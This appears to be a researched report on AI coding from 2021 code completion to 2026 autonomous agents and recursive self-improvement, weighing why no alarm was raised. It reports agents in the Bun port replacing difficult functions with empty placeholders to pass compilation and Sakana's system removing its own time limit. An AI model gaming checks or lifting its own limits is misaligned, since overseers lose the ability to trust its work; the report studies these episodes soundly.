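# The gradual arrival of AI coding, from code completion to autonomous agents, and why no single moment raised the alarm

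## What the claim says and what would test it

AI coding tools use large language models to write software for people or with them. In 2021 they finished lines a programmer had begun. By 2026 they could work through a list of tasks overnight, and the companies making the most capable AI models were using them to help build the next ones. People who worry about AI had long treated AI that builds AI as a sign of danger. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design still better ones.

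The AI company Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models were writing over 80% of the code merged into its codebase by May 2026. Accounts differ on when the shift happened. One programmer, in *Musings on the AI Apocalypse* (2025), dates the shock to around March 2025, after first trying a tool that could run and correct its own code. Daniel O'Connell, co-founder of the AI testing firm EquiStamp, says in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that "There's no single point", but he also says that in November 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, became as good as an average programmer at most tasks. The developer BekahHW, in *AI Has Entered the AI Development Loop*, picks February 2026. The newspaper Business Standard describes the industry's work toward self-improving AI as having gone on "without a single dramatic announcement". One explanation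 for the lack of both an agreed date and any alarm is that the change came too gradually for anyone to react to it.

### The stages, and what an alarm is

Code completion suggests the next words or lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. GitHub, the platform on which much of the world's software is developed, launched a preview of such a tool, Copilot, in June 2021 (GitHub, 2021). A programmer could write a comment describing what a function should do, and Copilot would suggest the code for it. According to GitHub, the tool drew on the comments and code already in the file.

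A chat assistant writes code on request, and the user copies it, runs it and corrects it. *Musings on the AI Apocalypse* describes the routine that developed, in which users ask for code, compile it, paste the error messages back into the chat, and often get a working fix.

With a coding agent, the user no longer has to copy and paste. The model reads the codebase, edits files, runs the code and tries again until the task is done. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to "fix the authentication bug" (a fault in the software that checks who a user is). The agent finds the relevant files, reads several of them, makes coordinated edits and runs the tests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code*, if a test fails, the agent reads the error, changes the code and reruns the tests.

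An unattended run is work that a coding agent does for hours or longer with nobody watching. In the example from *The Overnight Agent Pattern* (2026), a programmer queues up tasks, closes the laptop and wakes to proposed changes. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes the same shift among scientists. Most still managed an agent step by step, but a newer practice was to state the objective and leave a team of agents to work on it. Longer runs let a person hand over larger tasks. According to *Long-running Agents*, ten minutes is enough to fix a small bug, and ten hours is enough to build an entire feature.

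In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. This would happen if, for example, a future Claude chose the research, ran the experiments and trained the next Claude without human direction, and the next Claude then repeated the process. An agent that writes training code because an engineer asked for it does not meet this definition. Anthropic said in June 2026, "We are not there yet".

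The last term, alarm, means a public signal that leads people to treat a danger as real and to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the example of a fire alarm in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). People leave a building when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, whereas people who see smoke under a door glance at each other. Private worry is not an alarm in this sense, because it gives other people no reason to act. *Musings on the AI Apocalypse* describes a programmer who was shaken enough to have a serious conversation about it at home, but no one else had any reason to change what they were doing.

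### Four claims in one

"It happened too gradually for anyone to raise the alarm" contains four claims:

1. AI's part in writing code grew gradually.
2. In growing, it crossed a threshold that called for alarm.
3. The crossing did not register.
4. Gradualness is the reason it did not register.

The parts of the claim can fail separately. AI coding could have grown gradually without reaching any threshold that warranted an alarm. It could have crossed such a threshold and drawn loud objections that later accounts left out. Or it could have crossed one gradually and without objections, but the silence could have had a cause other than the gradual pace.

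### What it would mean for the growth to be gradual

A change can be both gradual and fast. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code went from low single digits to over 80% in about fifteen months, which is fast by most standards, but it may still have got there in small steps. In the sense that matters for alarm, a change is gradual when people see only a small part of it between one look and the next. Some people look more often than others. *November Inflection*, an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, notes that the Christmas break of 2025 gave programmers who had been too busy to play with AI a couple of weeks to try it. Someone who had used the tools every day that year would have seen the models improve in increments, while someone who came back to them at Christmas would have seen the same improvement all at once.

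The claim also depends on what grew. It could be capability, meaning what models can do. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives estimates from the research organisation METR of the length of task, in human working time, that models complete about half the time. These run from roughly 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in 2026, with several points between. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and a co-author of its June report.) It could also be product releases. Each release happens on a particular date, so a series of them is gradual only in the sense that each gives the machine a little more of the work than the one before.

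Use of coding agents can rise steeply without a similar rise in their ability. Greptile, a company that sells code-review software, found that fully autonomous agents wrote 0.86% of merged changes in February 2025 and 27.6% by the time *The Overnight Agent Pattern* reported the figure in August 2026. The article attributes the rise partly to better models but mostly to the systems around them, which schedule and monitor agents and isolate them so that they can't damage other work. The figures come from a vendor, and the explanation is an interpretation of them.

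A tool also has a level of authority, meaning what it may do without asking. In 2025 Anthropic published a table of permissions for Claude Code. The tool could read and search files freely, but needed a person's approval to edit a file or run a command. The person could also answer "yes, don't ask again", which held until the end of the session for edits and permanently within the project for a command. So a user could widen the tool's authority with one keystroke, without any change to the model.

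A sharp break in any of these series would count against gradual growth in that respect, and so would a large number of developers independently dating a change to the same few weeks. Some developers did point to the same weeks. *November Inflection* singles out the month in which Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5, and quotes the programmer Simon Willison on models that get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which many harder problems open up at once. If he is right, capability rose a little and usefulness rose a lot, so the change was gradual by one measure and sudden by the other. The same entry quotes Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming, and didn't realize at the time that it was his last. That he didn't notice fits gradual growth, even though it happened in the same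 weeks that others remember as a jump.

### Which threshold

AI has crossed some of the thresholds people have proposed, but not others. A weak one is AI that edits its own code. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* recalls that people once expected this to mean the end was near. In 2024, an automated research system from the Japanese company Sakana rewrote its code to remove a time limit. Its coding component had met a time-out error and fixed it in the obvious way, and the essay judged the episode boring.

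A stronger threshold is AI that helps to make its successor. In February 2026 OpenAI called its model GPT-5.3-Codex "instrumental in creating itself", though BekahHW, who quotes the line, adds that people still ran the research programme. A still stronger threshold is AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had written a threshold of that kind into its safety policy, and Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 treated it as reached. Five days earlier METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with human researchers still in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The strongest threshold is full recursive self-improvement, which no one in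 these accounts claims has been reached. Clark gives it a 60% or better chance of being possible by the end of 2028. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as claiming only "early signs" of it, and also cites many observers who see a large gap between agents that code on request and systems that improve themselves.

Much of the disagreement is about whether writing code is most of the work of building AI. Clark thinks AI can already automate vast parts, perhaps all, of AI engineering, and that it's not yet clear how much of AI research it will be able to automate. He doesn't think people can rely on that gap for long, because most progress comes from scaling a system up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and rarely from a new idea. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, answers that code is unusually well suited to training AI. A computer can check automatically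 whether code works, so developers can train models hard on it, but skill at checkable tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to choosing what to work on. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents managed the engineering but did not take feedback or drop approaches that had plainly failed.

If only the strongest threshold deserves an alarm, then nobody has missed one, because AI hasn't crossed that threshold. For the weaker thresholds, two kinds of evidence would count against the claim: AI failing to reach a level that somebody wrote down beforehand, or AI reaching a level that turned out to be trivial, as with Sakana. A threshold chosen afterwards can't test the claim, because with enough candidates to pick from, there will always be one that AI has crossed.

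### Registering, and with whom

A crossing registers with a group when some of its members say publicly, at or near the time, that it has happened and matters. This is more than noticing privately but less than alarm, which also requires people to act. Four groups should be considered separately because they saw different things.

Developers used the tools directly and could see the change for themselves. BekahHW wrote in March 2026 that "we crossed a recursive threshold in February and the internet yawned", and so had clearly noticed the crossing while reporting that it drew little reaction. The laboratories had internal figures that outsiders lacked, so people inside a company could notice a crossing months before anyone else could have known of it. The press and public depended on what the laboratories chose to publish. In May 2026 Clark still called the implications "under-discussed in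 popular media coverage". On 5 June Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Scientific American*, in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, that Anthropic wanted laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

Governments' awareness is the hardest to judge. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown later in 2026, President Trump disagreed, which at least shows that he had heard the call. But The Indian Express presents the call as a response to a series of break-ins by AI agents, and a government can react to break-ins without noticing any change in who writes code.

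Any claim of silence must therefore specify which group was silent and when. The claim is false for the press and at least one laboratory if it extends past June 2026. For earlier years, the evidence against it would be public statements with known dates, or decisions, in which one of the four groups treated AI's growing role in building AI as a danger.

### Whether gradualness did it

The causal claim is that people would have raised the alarm if the same change had arrived in one step. We can't observe that alternative, so we have to test the claim through comparisons.

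Abrupt events that drew no alarm would count against the claim. Sakana's system removed its time limit in a single, well-reported episode. Astral Codex Ten's explanation for the muted reaction is that once people see how a machine does something, it stops looking like the thing they feared. That explanation doesn't depend on pace. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.3-Codex was also a single announcement. Yudkowsky expected every sign of approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to stay open to dispute. Grace (2021) restates this as the prediction that no development will make open worry socially acceptable to everyone at once. That prediction implies silence after sudden progress as well as gradual progress, so silence alone can't show that gradual progress caused it.

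Laboratory experiments could support the claim if people reacted less to a change they saw in many small steps than to the same change seen all at once. So could evidence that sudden events in 2026 caused alarm while the steady growth over the same period caused none. Programmers who returned to the tools at Christmas 2025 offer a rougher comparison, because they saw in two weeks the changes that daily users had seen over a year. If gradual change kept people quiet, the returning programmers should have expressed more alarm than the daily users.

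## Product releases from 2021 to 2026 and what each handed over to the machine

When GitHub released Copilot in June 2021, a programmer still wrote, ran and approved the code, while a model suggested text along the way. By May 2026, one engineer could have dozens of agents rewrite a half-million-line program and review one another's work. The table lists the main releases in between and how the work was usually divided between person and model. "Works alone" means how long the model works before it needs a person.

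| Release | Who writes the code | Who runs it | Who approves it | How long it works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot (June 2021) | Person, with suggestions from the model | Person | Person, one suggestion at a time | One suggestion |
| ChatGPT (late 2022) | Model, on request | Person | Person, by copying it into the project | One reply |
| Chat inside code editors (2023) | Model, with the project's files in view | Person | Person, one set of edits at a time | One request |
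| Devin (March 2024) | Model | Model, in a sandbox | Person, at the end of the task | One task |
| Claude Code and Copilot's agent mode (February 2025) | Model | Model, on the developer's machine | Person, for each edit or command unless the person waives it | Until the next approval |
| Copilot's coding agent and OpenAI's Codex (May 2025) | Model | Model, in the cloud | Person, at the end of the task | One task, with others in parallel |
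| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (November and December 2025) | Model | Model | As in the tools above | Longer tasks in the same tools |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Model | Model | Person, at the end of the task | Days, with stock prompts such as "improve the game" |
| Claude Fable 5 running many agents (from May 2026) | Many copies of the model | The same copies | Other copies check each change, and a person merges the whole | Hours at a stretch, in a job of 11 days |

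### From suggesting code to running it

Copilot could only suggest code. GitHub warned on its preview page, *Your AI pair programmer*, that the tool did not test its suggestions, so the code might not even compile. When GitHub tried it on Python functions with their bodies removed, it filled in 43% correctly on the first attempt and 57% within ten attempts. Even so, some people feared for developers' jobs from the start. According to Hackaday's *GitHub Copilot and the Unfulfilled Promises of an Artificial Intelligence Future* (2021), reactions ranged from glee to predictions that companies would soon fire developers en masse.

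With ChatGPT, a person could ask for a whole program and get a draft, but the model could read only what the person pasted in. In one sample conversation that OpenAI (2022) published at the launch, a user pastes in faulty code and asks how to fix it, and the model first replies that this is difficult to say without more of the code. Chat inside the code editor removed that limit in 2023 by giving the model permission to read the project, though the person still ran the resulting code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI coding, describes how editors such as Cursor gave the model project-wide context so that it could coordinate changes across several files.

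Devin, which the start-up Cognition showed publicly in March 2024, had permission to run code. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) describes a model with its own command line, editor and browser inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Given a link to a bug report, Devin set up the project, reproduced the bug, wrote a fix and tested it. The user could wait and review the finished work. In one demonstration, Devin did a little of the work of building AI by setting up the fine-tuning (further training) of a large language model from a link to a research repository.

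LeadDev's *What is Devin and can it really replace developers?* (2024) reported "consternation" among developers around the world after the announcement. But Devin was not very good. It resolved only 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports from open-source projects. This was still a big improvement on the best earlier system, which had resolved 1.96%.

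### From approving each step to approving the result

Claude Code came out in February 2025 as the second item in an announcement about a model. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* described it as a limited research preview that let developers delegate substantial engineering tasks from their terminal, the text window for typing commands. According to the launch description quoted by the news site The American Bazaar, it could edit files, write and run tests, and push code to GitHub. Devin had edited files and run tests eleven months earlier, but Claude Code acted on the developer's own machine, where a mistake could damage real work, and Anthropic had it ask before it edited or ran anything. In his note on the release that day, Simon Willison (2025) instead wrote that "the big difference" was that Anthropic's model could now reason step by step before it answered. GitHub gave Copilot an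 agent mode in the same month.

Two products released in May 2025 moved the person's approval to the end of the job. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced*, an explainer from an Australian AI research organisation, describes both. A user could assign a task to GitHub's new coding agent and get back a pull request, a packaged set of changes for a person to review before merging. OpenAI's Codex ran each task in its own cloud sandbox and could work on several at once. Devin had offered nearly the same arrangement fourteen months earlier, but now a platform as widely used as GitHub offered it too.

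Unlike the other releases in the list, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in December, required users to hand over nothing new, because they went into tools that already had permission to edit, run and submit code. Yet Gradient Institute says developers discovered in November that Claude Code could build software fit for real use "fairly reliably, semi-autonomously", and some developers remember those weeks as the turning point.

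Coding tools were given permission to work unsupervised about twenty months before they were mostly competent to do so. Someone watching for a machine that could do a programmer's job unsupervised would have seen one announced in March 2024, when it mostly couldn't. By the time such a machine mostly could, its permissions were no longer news. This delay explains the lack of alarm differently from gradualness, although the two explanations are compatible. Gradient Institute favours gradualness. It calls the progression "fast and incremental" and gives this as part of the reason many outsiders missed it. That is plausible, but the explainer contains no evidence about how outsiders would have reacted to fewer, larger steps.

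### "Instrumental in creating itself"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, just under two months after GPT-5.2-Codex, according to heise online's *GPT-5.3-Codex*. OpenAI said the model had played a part in "creating itself", the first time it had made such a claim about any of its models. Among the releases covered here, that claim is the closest thing to an announcement that a threshold had been crossed.

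OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes a narrower role than that phrase implies. The research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for the release. Codex also tracked patterns during training, proposed fixes, and built applications in which researchers could compare the new model's behaviour with that of earlier ones. Engineers used it on the harness, the software that feeds a model its instructions and carries out its actions, and during the launch it adjusted the number of processors to match the traffic. When a researcher wanted to know how much more work the model did per turn, the model wrote simple text-matching rules, ran them over the session logs and reported the result.

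In these examples, people chose what to investigate and the model did the investigating. OpenAI did not claim that the model had designed its own architecture or decided how to train its successor. Saying that the model helped build "itself" is also an exaggeration, because the team used early versions to improve later ones, and for some of the examples OpenAI named only "Codex", its coding product, without saying which model it used. PCMag's *OpenAI's Newest GPT Model Helped to Build Itself* added that GPT-5.3-Codex had not been the primary tool in its own development.

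Few, if any, of the tasks in that list were new in February. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called the headline "Codex built itself" an overstatement because other software companies were already using AI to manage deployments, debug and handle test results. Werth, in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that helped build itself*, noted that Anthropic had recently said something similar about its product Claude Cowork. The model's test scores also improved unevenly. OpenAI reported 56.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 56.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but larger gains on tests of command-line work (from 64.0% to 77.3%) and operating a desktop computer (from 38.2% to 64.7%). The main new development was that OpenAI had used these abilities on its own training run and said so publicly.

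PCMag, Werth and The Decoder all put the model's part in building itself in their headlines. The Decoder's was *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself during training and deployment*. Werth asked whether this was a sign that AI was becoming self-improving. The Hans India's headline called the model "a Self-Improving AI", presenting self-improvement as a product feature. The public announcement and these headlines do not fit well with the idea that the change came in steps too small to notice. Ars Technica also noticed the model's role, but thought it was less significant than it sounded.

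When OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, it classified the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, but it added safeguards as a precaution. It also wrote that its team was "blown away" by the model's work on its own development.

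Developers could still code interactively with a model, as they had before agents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* presented a smaller, near-instant version of GPT‑5.3‑Codex for coding in real time. Developers who preferred to work this way might see little of what agents could do when left to run overnight.

### The Bun port, and the same job in 2021

Claude Code depends on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to release memory at the right moment, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed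 about a year to convert it to Rust from 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. He did it in 11 days in May 2026, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

Sumner began by discussing with Claude for about three hours how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he started on the rest. At the peak he ran 64 copies of Claude in groups of four. In each group, one copy wrote the code, two looked for faults in it, and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

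The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked at first. By the early hours of 6 May they had a complete draft with about 16,000 compiler errors, which they divided up and fixed. Then they turned to Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could be run on both the old version and the new one. Within two days of the first full run on the project's servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged more than a million new lines. At Anthropic's list prices the work would have cost about $165,000.

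Sumner had to monitor the agents for most of the 11 days. Two minutes into the first mass run, agents sharing a workspace were shelving and discarding one another's unsaved changes, so he had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, he added a rule requiring the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The agents also worked through the night, recording 798 sets of changes between 1 and 4 a.m. on 6 May.

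The Copilot of 2021 could not have attempted this port. It worked on the code around the programmer's cursor and cut off any file longer than a few hundred lines, while the average Bun file ran to about 370. A person would have had to accept every suggestion, and if each one supplied ten correct lines, the port would have taken about 53,500 acceptances. In late 2022 GitHub reported that users accepted 26% of the suggestions they saw. At that rate the person would have read some 206,000 suggestions, which at ten seconds each would take about fourteen working weeks. These numbers are only illustrative, but the result would have been the draft that the agents had by 6 May, with its thousands of compiler errors. Copilot could not run a compiler, so the person would have had to fix those errors by hand and then start on the tests, with most of the year's work still to do.

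A port suits agents unusually well because the old program serves as an exact specification and the tests check automatically whether the new one matches it. Most new software has neither. The port also introduced 19 known regressions (things that had stopped working), most of them from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Sumner's team found that a line that runs in every Zig build is left out of the release version in Rust, which removed a step that Bun needed. The team has since fixed all 19. Sumner works for Anthropic and has an interest in the story, but outsiders can check some of it. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun.

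The change in May was in what the human approved, not in the length of the job, since GPT-5.3-Codex could already work for days. Nobody can read a million lines of code in 11 days, so although Sumner read a lot of it side by side with the original, he mostly checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. When something went wrong, he corrected the process that produced the code and left the code itself to the agents. He kept the final decision to merge for himself.

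The port also meant that Claude had rewritten software on which Claude Code runs. Versions of Claude Code from 17 June onward use the Rust version of Bun. The change made startup 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise, in Sumner's words, "barely anyone noticed", meaning that nothing broke. Programmers who discussed the port tended to focus on programming. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer quoted by Willison on the day of the merge, concluded that languages had become interchangeable, since Bun could now move to almost any of them in a week or two. *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), a response from the Zig side, opened with Sumner's habits as an engineer. The US government did intervene with the model itself. According to Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner was at first reluctant to say much about the port because export controls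 had made Fable unavailable.

### Two scales of autonomy

Researchers have tried to mark the stages of AI coding with numbered levels, and they don't agree on where the important lines are. Jha and colleagues define six levels by what the agent may do without permission and what a person must still approve:

- **L0:** the tool suggests the next words or lines, and the person approves each suggestion.
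- **L1:** the model writes fragments on request, and the person decides whether to copy them.
- **L2:** the model proposes edits across files, and the person approves each set.
- **L3:** the agent runs commands and tests while a person supervises and approves risky steps.
- **L4:** the agent does the whole task, and the person approves the outcome.
- **L5:** the agent starts maintenance and improvement work on its own, and people set the policies and handle exceptions.

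They single out two of these as changes in security. At L3, a flaw can affect the developer's machine because the agent acts on its own proposals. At L4, a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it.

*Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-level scale, modelled on the one for self-driving cars, based on how broad an instruction the machine can take. Level 0 is typing by hand and Level 1 is ordinary autocomplete. Copilot is at Level 2 because it can turn a description of a function into code. A Level 3 system can take a technical goal, such as adding a caching layer (which stores recent results to avoid repeated work), then make a plan and carry it out. A Level 4 system would take a broad mandate in one domain, such as keeping a payment service reliable, and a Level 5 system would do so in any domain. Hassan and colleagues call the move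 from Level 2 to Level 3 "more than an incremental step" because it changes the relationship between the person and the computer.

Hassan and colleagues place one tool at Level 2 that Jha and colleagues would place at L0 when it completes lines. The two scales differ more over agents. Hassan and colleagues group Devin, Claude Code and Codex as products that aim for Level 3. The Bun port would also belong at that level, since "rewrite this program in Rust" is a technical goal, and so the last major step on their scale came in early 2024. On Jha and colleagues' scale, there was a further step whenever a user stopped approving individual actions. Jha and colleagues stress that their levels describe how someone uses an agent, and that the same agent can work at L2 one day and L4 the next. If they are right, no release date can mark that step, because each user takes it separately by changing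 a setting.

Bun has since moved slightly past L4. A testing program feeds it malformed input around the clock and sends any bug it finds to Claude, which reproduces the bug and proposes a fix. Claude had proposed about 15 fixes this way by July 2026. No person asks for the work, which is the defining feature of L5, but people still review every fix.

Neither scale depends on what the software is for. An agent that repairs an online shop and an agent that debugs the training run of the next AI model get the same level if they have the same permissions and equally broad instructions. OpenAI's use of Codex on GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore not have raised Codex's level on either scale.

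## How much code AI writes, and how fast the share rose

Scales of autonomy rank what a coding tool may do, but a highly autonomous agent might still write very little of a company's code. Several AI companies have published figures for the share AI writes. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in *Cloud Next ‘26*, a post for a Google conference. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives two earlier figures for Google, and Kanchwala (2026) gives another in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. The Microsoft figure below comes from TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, and the OpenAI figure comes from *RSI Is the New AGI*.

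| Date | Company | AI's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | 25% | New code |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged code |
| April 2025 | Google | About 30% | New code |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | 20–30% | Code in some projects |
| Fall 2025 | Google | 50% | New code |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | About 80% | Code that AI wrote or co-wrote |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code |
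| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Merged code |

### What counts as written by AI

Google does not appear to have published a definition of its headline figure. Pichai described the code as AI-generated and approved by engineers, which leaves open whether Google counts characters, lines or whole changes.

In *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, Google engineers Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026) define the share of code that comes from one tool, code completion. They divide the characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by all characters accepted, typed or pasted, excluding very large pastes. The share was 28.7% over four weeks in March 2025. It rises to 70.6% for the same period if all pasted text is left out of the denominator. Google Research's earlier *AI in software engineering at Google* used the calculation without pasted text.

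Those two percentages imply that of every 100 characters, about 29 came from AI, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. So AI wrote under a third of the code if pasted text is counted, and over two-thirds if it is excluded.

The 28.7% is close to the 30% that Pichai gave a month later, so the headline figure may have begun as a measure of this kind, though this is a guess. If so, Google must have changed the measure since, because an agent that edits files by itself makes no suggestions for a programmer to accept.

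The share can also rise without any improvement in the model. When Google's engineers began reusing recent suggestions to make them appear faster, the AI share of code rose by 41% relative to its earlier level.

Anthropic counts lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. It calls this count conservative because its tracing has gaps and other software automatically generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

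The starting figure may be too low for a similar reason. Before Claude Code, Anthropic's staff copied snippets from a chatbot into their editors, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it could trace those snippets to Claude. If it couldn't, part of the rise from low single digits came from better record-keeping.

These differences make a direct comparison between the two companies misleading. Google's 25% in late 2024 does not show that it was far ahead of Anthropic, since accepted completions probably made up much of Google's number and Anthropic may not have counted them at all. Each company's own trend is more useful, provided the company kept counting the same thing.

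### Code per engineer at Anthropic

Anthropic has also published the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day, which stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. The number began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began working alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

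Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll, its research staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold, which Anthropic also thought somewhat high. The baseline is not entirely clear, because the report's introduction compares the current rate with 2021–2025, while the fuller account compares it with 2024.

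The two bends are evidence against a smooth rise, and the first is the stronger evidence. A steady growth rate can't produce four flat years followed by a climb, and the climb began when Claude gained the ability to run code. The second bend could be partly an effect of the chart's linear scale. An eightfold rise is three doublings, or roughly one every six months from the end of 2024, and growth at that constant rate would also look steeper in 2026 than in 2025.

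Combining the two Anthropic series gives an estimate of how much code Claude writes per engineer. If an engineer's output in 2024 was 100 lines, Claude wrote perhaps three of them. By the second quarter of 2026, output had risen to 800 lines, and Claude wrote 80% of them, or 640. On these rough numbers, Claude's output per engineer grew about 200-fold, while its share grew about 27-fold. A share has to level off as it nears 100%, even if the amount of code keeps growing.

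The other 160 lines are more than the engineer's whole output in 2024. People at Anthropic probably weren't typing more than before (one employee said they hadn't written any code in about five months), so Claude likely wrote some of those lines too.

There are signs of the same growth outside Anthropic. GitHub received roughly one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in all of 2025. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 GitHub was receiving 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 weekly average.

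### Counts by outsiders

Researchers outside the companies have tried to measure AI's share of code in two ways, by judging from the code itself whether AI wrote it and by looking for traces that coding tools leave in a project's records.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, used the first method. They needed examples of human and AI code that did the same job, so they took functions written in 2018, before capable code-writing models existed, and had one language model describe each function in English. A second model then wrote a new function from the description. They trained a classifier to distinguish the human functions from the AI ones, and ran it on Python code that developers contributed to public GitHub projects from 2019 to 2024.

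Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in the version published in *Science*, estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions from US developers at the end of 2024. The share was 23–24% in Germany and France, about 20% in India, and lower in Russia and China. The US share was 5% in 2022, according to ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US*, so it rose by an average of one percentage point a month or less.

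That average hides some jumps, even in the years of code completion and chat, though they started from a low base. The 2025 version reports "abrupt shifts" in the US curve at the preview of Copilot, the launch of ChatGPT and the release of GPT-4 and its rivals.

The classifier makes mistakes. Given a random AI-written function and a random human-written one, it rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. It was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations. The study also covers only public Python code, and its data end two months before Claude Code came out. Its estimate for December 2024 appeared in *Science* in January 2026, a long delay in a field where Google's own figure rose from about 30% to 75% in a year.

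For the period since then, researchers have mostly counted the traces that AI tools leave. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, searched GitHub for pull requests by five agents, using clues such as a bot account's name or a line crediting Claude as co-author. They found 456,535 up to 22 June 2025. OpenAI's Codex accounted for 411,621 of these, although it had been available for only five weeks. The other four agents had produced about 45,000 in the first half of the year.

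Even a jump that large doesn't settle whether the change was gradual, because the count is a poor guide to how much software the agents were writing. It isn't a share, since there is no total to compare it with. Only 7,122 of the pull requests went to projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and reviewers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. One developer submitted 164 pull requests in three days with an agent's help, after submitting 176 over three years without one.

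The count also missed most of Claude Code's work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared a later version of Li and colleagues' dataset with its own search of commits. The dataset had 814,522 pull requests from Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code, while the search traced 843 commits to Codex and 850,157 to Claude Code. The two tools submit work differently, and merging a Codex pull request often erases the record that Codex wrote the code.

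Even among commits, the count depends heavily on which clues researchers search for. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits by searching for Claude's own account, and about 30 times as many when they also searched commit messages. They treat the larger number as a minimum because they don't know how many of Claude Code's commits both searches missed.

By combining several clues, they found that agents' share of commits in projects that used them rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The share quadrupled in three months, but the gain was only about 1.7 percentage points a month. These shares are far below the companies' figures, partly because undetected AI work counts as human and partly because a project needed only one agent commit to enter the sample.

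Another series counts projects that show any trace of an agent:

- **Mid-October 2025:** 15–19%, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026).
- **21 February 2026:** 22–29%, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), which dates most of the adoption to March–October 2025.
- **Early April 2026:** 26–33%, according to Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*.

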